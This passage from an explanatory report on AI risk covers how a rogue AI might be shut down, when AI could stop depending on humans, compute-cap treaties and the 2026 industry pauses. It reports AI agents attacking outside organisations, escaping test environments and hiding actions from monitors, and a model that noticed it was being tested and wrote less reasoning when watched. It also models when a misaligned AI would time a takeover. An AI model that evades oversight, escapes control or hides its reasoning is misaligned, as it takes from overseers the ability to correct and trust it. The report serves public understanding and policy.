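This leaves few cases in which the pulse would be the best choice. If people knew where the AI was running, Vermeer thinks they would do better with a less destructive measure, such as cutting power to a group of data centres. If they didn't know, they would need to cover huge areas and could still miss some copies. The time gained would also rise only with the logarithm of the damage, as with any one-off attack on a growing rival.

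### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop an AI from spreading further and its copies from working together. The internet has no central switch, and its designers built it to keep working when parts fail. Vermeer considers three ways to attack the internet.

The first would use the system through which networks share information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies, known as Tier 1 providers, withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control almost all of these companies simultaneously, but no list of them has been published and most are probably based outside the United States. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically.

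The domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, looks easier to shut down. Its top level consists of 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Shutting down the root servers would have no immediate effect because other servers store their information, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. Vermeer doubts that this would stop a capable AI, because domain names exist for people's convenience.

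The third method is to cut physical connections. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active internet exchange points worldwide, where networks meet to pass on traffic. Submarine cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, carry over 99% of traffic between continents. Disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer thinks it is physically impossible in the time available.

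A partial shutdown of the internet might be achievable. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. The network is concentrated in places. In 2016, an estimated 50% to 70% of all traffic passed through data centres in one county in Virginia. But major companies also have private networks and cables, and satellite links would remain.

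Even a successful internet shutdown would hinder the AI without eradicating it, and people would have to find the remaining copies without using the internet. In the growth model from earlier in the report, the shutdown would lower the AI's growth rate, which helps more than destroying a share of its resources once. But the benefit lasts only as long as the shutdown. Banks, traffic control, public safety and the armed forces all rely on the internet, so people would be under pressure to restore it within days or weeks. Any copies they hadn't found could then communicate again.

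### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's last option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue system. One version, which he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power so the rogue AI can't use it. They would also be a nuisance to everyone else. An off-switch would let people clean up afterwards, but Vermeer notes that the rogue AI might find and use it.

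The other version is a hunter/killer AI, which would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them. It would have an advantage in computing power, since it could use whole data centres while the rogue system might have to rely on scattered devices.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. Nobody can yet state most of the technical requirements for digital vermin. A hunter would have to be capable enough to defeat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control, and these two requirements may be incompatible. Restrictions that kept it safe might make it too slow to win, but without them it might become a second rogue system.

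An escaped system is harder to stop the more capable it is. A narrow program might be able to remove an agent like the one in the white paper's case, much as antivirus software removes a worm. A program meant to stop a superintelligence would probably need to be nearly as capable as the superintelligence. People would then need to have solved the alignment problem for that program, even though they had just failed to solve it for the escaped system.

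Vermeer also suggests combining the options. People might first use AI tools to attack the rogue system, then shut down parts of the internet to keep it from spreading again, and hold nuclear pulses in reserve. The order matters because the AI tools travel over the network and can't reach much once it is down. He concludes that even this combination might not be enough, and that if no good response exists, people have to prevent the crisis.

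He is pessimistic about measures that one country could take alone and in a hurry. He didn't assess what many countries could do together with a plan, but he expects such coordination to make other options available.

### Who would give the order

All these measures require somebody to recognise what is happening. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, tested how officials might do this. They ran a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 players in total, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

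In the first of two turns, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun to take over factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

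The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they favoured a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the right response later.

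The players found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the second turn every group wanted to strike back at the AI, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared vigilantes would wreck systems needed for the recovery.

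Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the second turn. This is only informed opinion, and the designers had written a scenario in which the AI was already winning. However, the players received confirmation after a week of who had attacked them, an advantage a real government might not have. Even OpenAI took about a week to link the July attack to its own agents.

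Christiano's second Hinton Lecture suggests that an AI might deliberately make attribution harder. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that an AI resisting a company or government could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people with different goals. If a government then took drastic steps to shut AI down, he said, it would be "very unclear what is happening", and an ordinary person might not know whether the cause was an AI or a government or technology company abusing AI.

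BetaKit reports that Christiano also thinks it could be difficult to get enough people to agree to a shutdown, particularly if AI disrupted their efforts to coordinate. Such disruption would weaken every measure that needs cooperation. A data-centre operator ordered to switch everything off would have to believe that the order was genuine and the danger real. Many people would also lose money or services they relied on, which would give them a reason to doubt the danger. The persuasion experiments in the section on confinement make AI disruption more plausible, though nobody has tested whether AI could keep a government from acting in an emergency.

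According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin's introduction to Christiano's lectures, Christiano also thinks the attack in the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. People recovered from the incident with ordinary measures, which is good evidence that they can stop agents that aren't trying to defeat them, but much weaker evidence that they can stop agents that are.

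### Preparing before an escape

As of late 2026, the people responsible for stopping an escaped system would have a good chance against a moderately capable one that ran on a few known sites in one country and couldn't move quickly, but a poor chance against a superintelligence that had already spread. For the wide range of systems between these two, the result would depend on how well people had prepared.

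*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that authorities can't inspect AI chips or shut them down without knowing where they are. It adds that once developers have trained a dangerous system, limits on training would matter less, and governments would have to concentrate on the computers that can run it. Running a model takes less hardware than training it, so a register that covered only the largest training sites would miss many of the places where the system could run.

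Officials would also need agreements with the people who control the equipment. The players in the RAND exercise wanted to work out in advance with manufacturers, some of them foreign, a way to shut down particular robots and vehicles. They also asked for means of communication that a rogue AI couldn't corrupt, backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing. None of these requires new science, but officials can't easily set them up during an attack, especially if it has made their telephones and email unreliable.

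Another way to prepare is to make the targets harder to damage. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is more hopeful than Vermeer's about protecting critical infrastructure from a future superintelligence. Unlike aligning AI with its owner, such protection, if it worked, would also help against a hostile state, a criminal or an AI company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Hardening is difficult because defenders would have to protect a very large number of systems against an attacker that might be better than they are at finding flaws.

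If developers slowed down as Christiano proposes, a shutdown plan could become a condition for building the next system. Companies could rehearse the plan while their systems were still weak enough for a failed drill to do little harm.

The value of such rehearsals depends on how fast an escaped system spreads. Suppose its copies double every two days. If the authorities take ten days to find it, agree on the danger and act, they face 32 times as many copies as at the start. If preparation cuts that delay to one day, they face about 1.4 times as many.

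## How long an AI would depend on people

Vermeer assessed options for globally shutting down an AI that could function without human maintainers. No AI system could do that in 2026. People run the power stations, make the chips and replace broken parts, so an AI that destroyed human industry would soon lose its power supply. This gives people a deterrent, but only until AI systems can maintain themselves.

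### The deterrent

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND studied whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They found that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Diseases or powerful greenhouse gases could conceivably kill everyone, but either plan would be immensely difficult to carry out.

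According to the study, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

The last condition matters because killing everyone would take time. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The AI would have to keep working through society's collapse to find the survivors. The study concludes that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" first (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

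Scott Alexander makes the same point on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If an AI released a bioweapon today, the power stations would stop and the data centres would turn off. He can imagine an AI with goals so strange that it wouldn't mind, but thinks this unlikely.

This deterrent works without anyone deciding to use it, as long as the AI wants to survive and understands what it depends on. People could also threaten, for example, to stop work or destroy data centres, but they would have to coordinate to carry out these threats.

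Neither kind of deterrent would necessarily prevent a takeover. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks it plausible that AI systems could control the world while still relying on people for important physical work. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled. An AI that needed workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to let them govern themselves.

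### What self-sufficiency requires

Cotra, who works at METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and machines that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would need to take over at least six kinds of work.

| Requirement | What the AIs would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run and repair power stations and the grid, and build more | New capacity takes years to build |
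| Chips | Make silicon wafers and etch circuits into them | Much of the expertise is unwritten |
| Mining | Extract quartz, metals and fuel | The sites are scattered around the world |
| Repair | Replace worn parts in machines, cables and buildings | Faults vary, and many are hard to reach |
| Transport | Move materials and finished parts | Rare situations can defeat automatic vehicles |
| Robots | Build and maintain the machines that do this work | Current robots have poor hands and wear out |

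In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon this could happen. Lee doubts that robots will soon match the human body. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He also expects the last few per cent of each job to be the hardest to automate. He says Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which required a hundredfold reduction in failures.

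Cotra thinks robots' intelligence limits them more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots far more useful. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

Chips may be the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. Companies such as Google design their own AI chips, but Cotra says they still depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. She also says TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

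Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a problem on a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error.

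An AI could survive without people for a while even if it weren't yet self-sufficient. Suppose it had a solar farm, a store of spare parts and enough robots for basic repairs, but couldn't make new chips. If 10% of its chips failed each year, about half would still work after six and a half years, and 12% after twenty. It might also redesign its software to run on fewer chips. The AI could then survive the loss of human industry if it learned to make chips before too many failed. This would be feasible if learning took five years, but much harder if it took thirty.

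### Estimates of the window

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He also sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

There are far too few robots today for an AI to stop depending on people. Factories were using 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts about 2 million of them in China. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

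Humanoid robots are rarer, and counts of shipments conflict. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) puts worldwide shipments at about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports another research firm's count of more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

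The firm behind the lowest count expects shipments of about 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and half a million in 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year. If that rate continued, the total built would reach 20 million sometime in 2036. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, so this simple extrapolation roughly fits her ten-year forecast. But it assumes that every robot is equal to a worker and that none wears out.

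Growth could be much faster if AI learned to do all the mental work that people do. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving estimates how quickly a fully automated economy could expand. He uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today a new factory is of little use without workers. If factories could also make machines to do the workers' jobs, the economy could reinvest most of its output in further growth.

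Assuming no new technology, Binder calculates that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years including construction delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, which allows for changes in production methods, gives a central estimate of four to eight months.

The first few years would be slower because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the sector that most limits growth with current technology.

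Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. That time depends partly on how durable the robots are. Binder points out that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks of continuous work. If it broke down permanently after one week, it would have replaced only about $5,000 of labour.

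Fast growth also doesn't guarantee self-sufficiency. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do the remaining ones. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. During that time the machine economy might produce more than today's economy and still halt if people stopped working.

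A new technology could end an AI's dependence on people without a large robot workforce. Cotra suggests that a superintelligence might design microscopic, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades, and Alexander says that nanotechnology able to sustain an industrial civilisation may be physically impossible. If it is possible, people counting robots would have little warning that the dependence was ending.

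### The AI that waits

The main objection to relying on the deterrent is that an AI could wait to attack until it no longer depends on people. Alexander describes an AI that behaves much like today's systems and passes enough tests for its makers to release it. Companies and armed forces then replace workers and soldiers with robots because the robots are cheaper or better. Once machines run the whole supply chain, the AI can kill everyone without cutting off its own electricity.

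People themselves would then have met two of RAND's conditions, by connecting the AI to physical systems and building the machines that made human maintainers unnecessary. The AI would have to hide its aims, but not the factories, because companies would want those anyway. Existential Risk Observatory's reply to the RAND study, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that an AI already in control would be in no hurry, because people would probably never regain control.

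Binder explains why it would be hard to stop companies and governments from automating. If one American state banned the robots, investors could build in another. If the United States refused them and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. With output doubling every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production.

An AI that had not yet gained control would have more reason to hurry, because people might detect its aims or replace it with a model with different aims. Suppose it had a 5% chance of taking over now, or a 90% chance in ten years if it had not been detected or replaced by then. If the risk of either were 10% a year, waiting would give it about a 31% chance overall, so it would do better to wait. If the risk were 30% a year, waiting would give it only about a 2.5% chance, so it would do better to act now.

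Better detection could therefore provoke an early attempt. In this example people would still be safer, because the attempt would have a 5% chance of success instead of 31%. But even a failed attempt might kill many people. Replacing the model would not help if its successor had the same aims.

### How many people it would need

An AI that depends on most of humanity is in a much weaker position than one that needs only a few thousand willing helpers. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people an AI would need, because it could recruit or coerce a small group. On this view, full self-sufficiency comes too late to be the only warning.

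Lee imagines people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse. He doubts that thousands of people would be enough, because the work is spread around the world. Even if a machine could do 99% of a job in a Chilean mine, someone would still have to be there to do the rest.

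Even if an AI needed 40 million people, that would be only about one person in 200, so a worldwide strike could fail even if 99% of people took part. It would have a better chance if the strikers included the few people who knew how to run a chip factory or repair a particular part of the grid. Deterrence therefore depends less on how many people the AI needs than on how easily it can replace those who refuse.

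Many of the people helping a misaligned AI might not know it. An engineer at a power station serves every customer on the grid, including any data centre that runs such an AI. Others might help knowingly because an AI had made them rich or powerful. Binder warns that full automation would also mean governments no longer needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Such a government could work with an AI against the wishes of most of its population.

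### Time to notice and bargain

Dependence can still help people. An AI that needs them can't immediately eliminate them, and they may have years to discover its aims and negotiate. This works only if someone recognises the danger while people still have something to withhold. Cotra points out that a misaligned AI would try to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. An AI secretly buying robots would be suspicious, but in Alexander's scenario the robots arrive through ordinary investment.

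Inspecting the AI itself might then provide better evidence. Alexander imagines researchers finding worrying thoughts in the system, and its developers spending six extra weeks on alignment before releasing it anyway. People gain time from a warning only if they are willing to delay a product or stop automating.

People would also need to know whether the AI still depended on them. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. A map of the supply chain would reduce this uncertainty, and governments could use it to reserve some essential jobs for people. They would have to do so in every country that could supply the missing work.

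Finally, people would need to be able to manage without the AI for longer than it could manage without them. If a city had two weeks of food without AI-run deliveries, and the AI's data centres could run for two months without human workers, a strike would hurt the city first. Transport that worked without AI and stockpiles of food would make the threat of a strike more credible. Even then, a bargain would protect people permanently only if the AI had some reason to keep it once it no longer needed them.

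## Delaying the building of superintelligence

Humans would not need to bargain with a superintelligence as long as none had been built. Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a handful of companies make nearly all of them, so governments that wanted to stop this work could start with those companies. Keeping it stopped would be harder, because better methods keep reducing the number of chips developers need.

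### How a treaty would work

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It is a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Members would not sell AI chips to outsiders, which would give other countries a reason to join. The halt might last for decades, until alignment researchers had had years of success and experts agreed that their methods worked.

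The treaty limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
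| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The upper limit Scher and colleagues propose for training compute is a third of what went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Compute can be measured, as explosive yield could be when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

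To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would give each country 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to house it at a declared site. Each country would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so a group that stayed just below the registration threshold would find it hard to break the ban.

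Small clusters are harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100 chips from its size and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. New chips are easier to track, because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

At each site, inspectors would check what the chips were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one, so slow cables could let a company keep offering its existing chatbot but prevent it from training a new one. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chips with secure built-in controls might eventually make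 site visits unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues think these would take two to five years to develop.

If a country broke the treaty or refused to join, the coalition would start with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. Its members could then disrupt the country's project. Experience with nuclear weapons suggests that this kind of pressure often works but sometimes fails. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built weapons. A treaty on superintelligence might not survive even one such failure.

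### Why a compute cap wears out

A cap on compute limits what AI can do only while advanced AI takes a lot of compute. Suppose that superintelligence now needs R times the permitted amount, and that the requirement falls by a factor of q each year. A fixed cap then lasts for

t = ln(R) / ln(q) years.

The table shows the result when R is 1,000 (author's arithmetic).

| Factor by which the requirement falls each year | How long the cap lasts | Extra time from a cap ten times lower |
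|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 60 | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |

Scher and colleagues use the three-fold rate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published an estimate of about six-fold, and MIRI published one of about 60-fold. These estimates are too far apart to tell whether the cap would last for two years or six. The rates also describe how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model falls, and may not hold for a capability that no model has yet. The factor of 1,000 is only an assumption. If superintelligence needed just ten times the permitted compute, the cap would last about two years even at the slowest rate.

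Progress can also come in jumps. Ho's 2024 study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would immediately shorten the 6.3 years in the table to 4.5.

Inspection becomes harder for the same reason. At the three-fold rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^22 in about four years, and developers could then train it without approval. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

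They would therefore restrict research as well, though they dislike the idea. The treaty would cover research on better ways to train general AI, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements to AI chips or how companies make them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. If these restrictions slowed the yearly gain from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, the cap in the example would last 17 years instead of 6.3. At 1.1-fold it would last about 72 years. Slowing research can therefore gain much more time than lowering the cap, but the cap will still eventually stop working unless progress stops.

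Governments and scientists have restricted research before. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and in 1975 biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. They would have much more trouble finding a small team trying a different approach on ordinary computers.

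Existing models now make such a halt harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the models of the time were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By November 2026, METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. A halt that began now would probably also have to control what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting the training of new ones.

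### Threats of sabotage and a narrower ban

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats more than on inspectors. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival that was about to gain dominance through AI, first by hacking the project and if necessary by attacking its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain by seeking dominance. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

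Deterrence has the advantage that rivals don't have to trust each other or sign anything. But a state would have to notice a dangerous project in time, judge correctly that it had gone too far, and be able to stop it. There is no obvious point at which to act, because each model is usually only somewhat better than the last. A state might wait too long to prevent the danger, or strike too early and risk starting a war over an ordinary product. Deterrence would also weaken as compute requirements fell, because smaller projects are harder to detect and attack.

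States could combine threats with a treaty. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, mentions that countries could cooperate by building data centres that the other side could easily attack if cooperation broke down. MIRI's draft treaty would have a similar effect, because it would gather many chips at known sites, which are easier to disable.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a narrower ban in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). It would cover only AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, would be allowed even if it outperforms any biologist at the task, because it does only one job and does not act on its own.

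Aguirre's ban would preserve more of AI's benefits than a low cap on all large training runs. But it would be harder to enforce, because a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by running it in a loop and giving it tools, with little or no extra training. A rule about finished products would therefore not be enough, and Aguirre also proposes limits on compute.

### Slowing companies in one country

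A government could start by slowing AI companies in its own country. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks the United States could do this with almost no preparation. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways to do it, starting with the simplest, a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, leaving none for training new ones.

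Another proposal is to divide up each company's computing power. For instance, 70% might go to customers, 25% to safety research and 5% to making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other AI research, so the proposal would require companies to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that used that share to build better models would then give its discoveries to competitors.

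The third proposal is to let companies use an AI model in their AI research only once the model is at least nine months old. This would have the greatest effect if AI were improving itself quickly. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successor.

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set level, such as 1% a month. Even this limit would allow a large cumulative risk. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months (author's arithmetic).

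The AI Futures Project gives that 40% as an example of what such rules might achieve while the United States stayed ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. It acknowledges that the limit is enormously high compared with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The assessors would also need to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% one using largely subjective estimates.

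### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after their agents attacked outside organisations during tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that after the Hugging Face incident, the company first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial, error and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* says that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

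On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic then disclosed a pause of its own in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which says that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it has since resumed most of this work under new safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), one of these safeguards blocks any action that looks like an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

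OpenAI's second pause, after the incident of 20 September, covered training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

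The company used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separately found several vulnerabilities in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

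These pauses led to better security, but they did much less to show that the models were aligned. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model Astra, which detected about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

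In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, so that a slowdown would be possible if the world needed one. The letter didn't ask for an immediate halt. The count of employees comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should start slowing down. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now believes one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers use the time well. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face could take over the whole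 internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic has committed to this regardless of what other companies decide. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though they would need government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training, so his plan is much weaker than MIRI's.

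Governments did not go as far. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which limits training. Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, because without verification neither country could be sure that the other had slowed down.

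### Whether rivals would carry on

Rodriguez points out that a company loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals each week it holds back, so no company wants to slow down first. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Carlsmith thinks regulation could solve this problem within one country, because settling conflicts of this kind is a normal job for a government.

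Delay is harder between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

People often describe this race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith disputes this with an example. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and survivors live in a world somewhere between one led by your country and one led by your rival.

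For a country that values extinction at 0 and a world it leads at 1, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 0.5. Holding back as well is worth 0.9 times the value the country places on a shared world, so it is the better choice if that value is more than about 0.56 (author's arithmetic). But if the rival races, the country does better to race too, because coming first gives it both a lower risk and a better result.

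Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so verification could be enough to keep both from racing. Carlsmith acknowledges that this fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger. A leader who put the risk of racing at 5% would value racing at 0.95 and would probably race whatever the rival did.

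Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI and currently have a substantial lead in compute. On this view, a slowdown that let China catch up could be worse than no slowdown. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train their models on the answers of American ones and could steal American models. If that is right, a US pause might delay superintelligence by somewhat more than six months, though nobody knows how much more.

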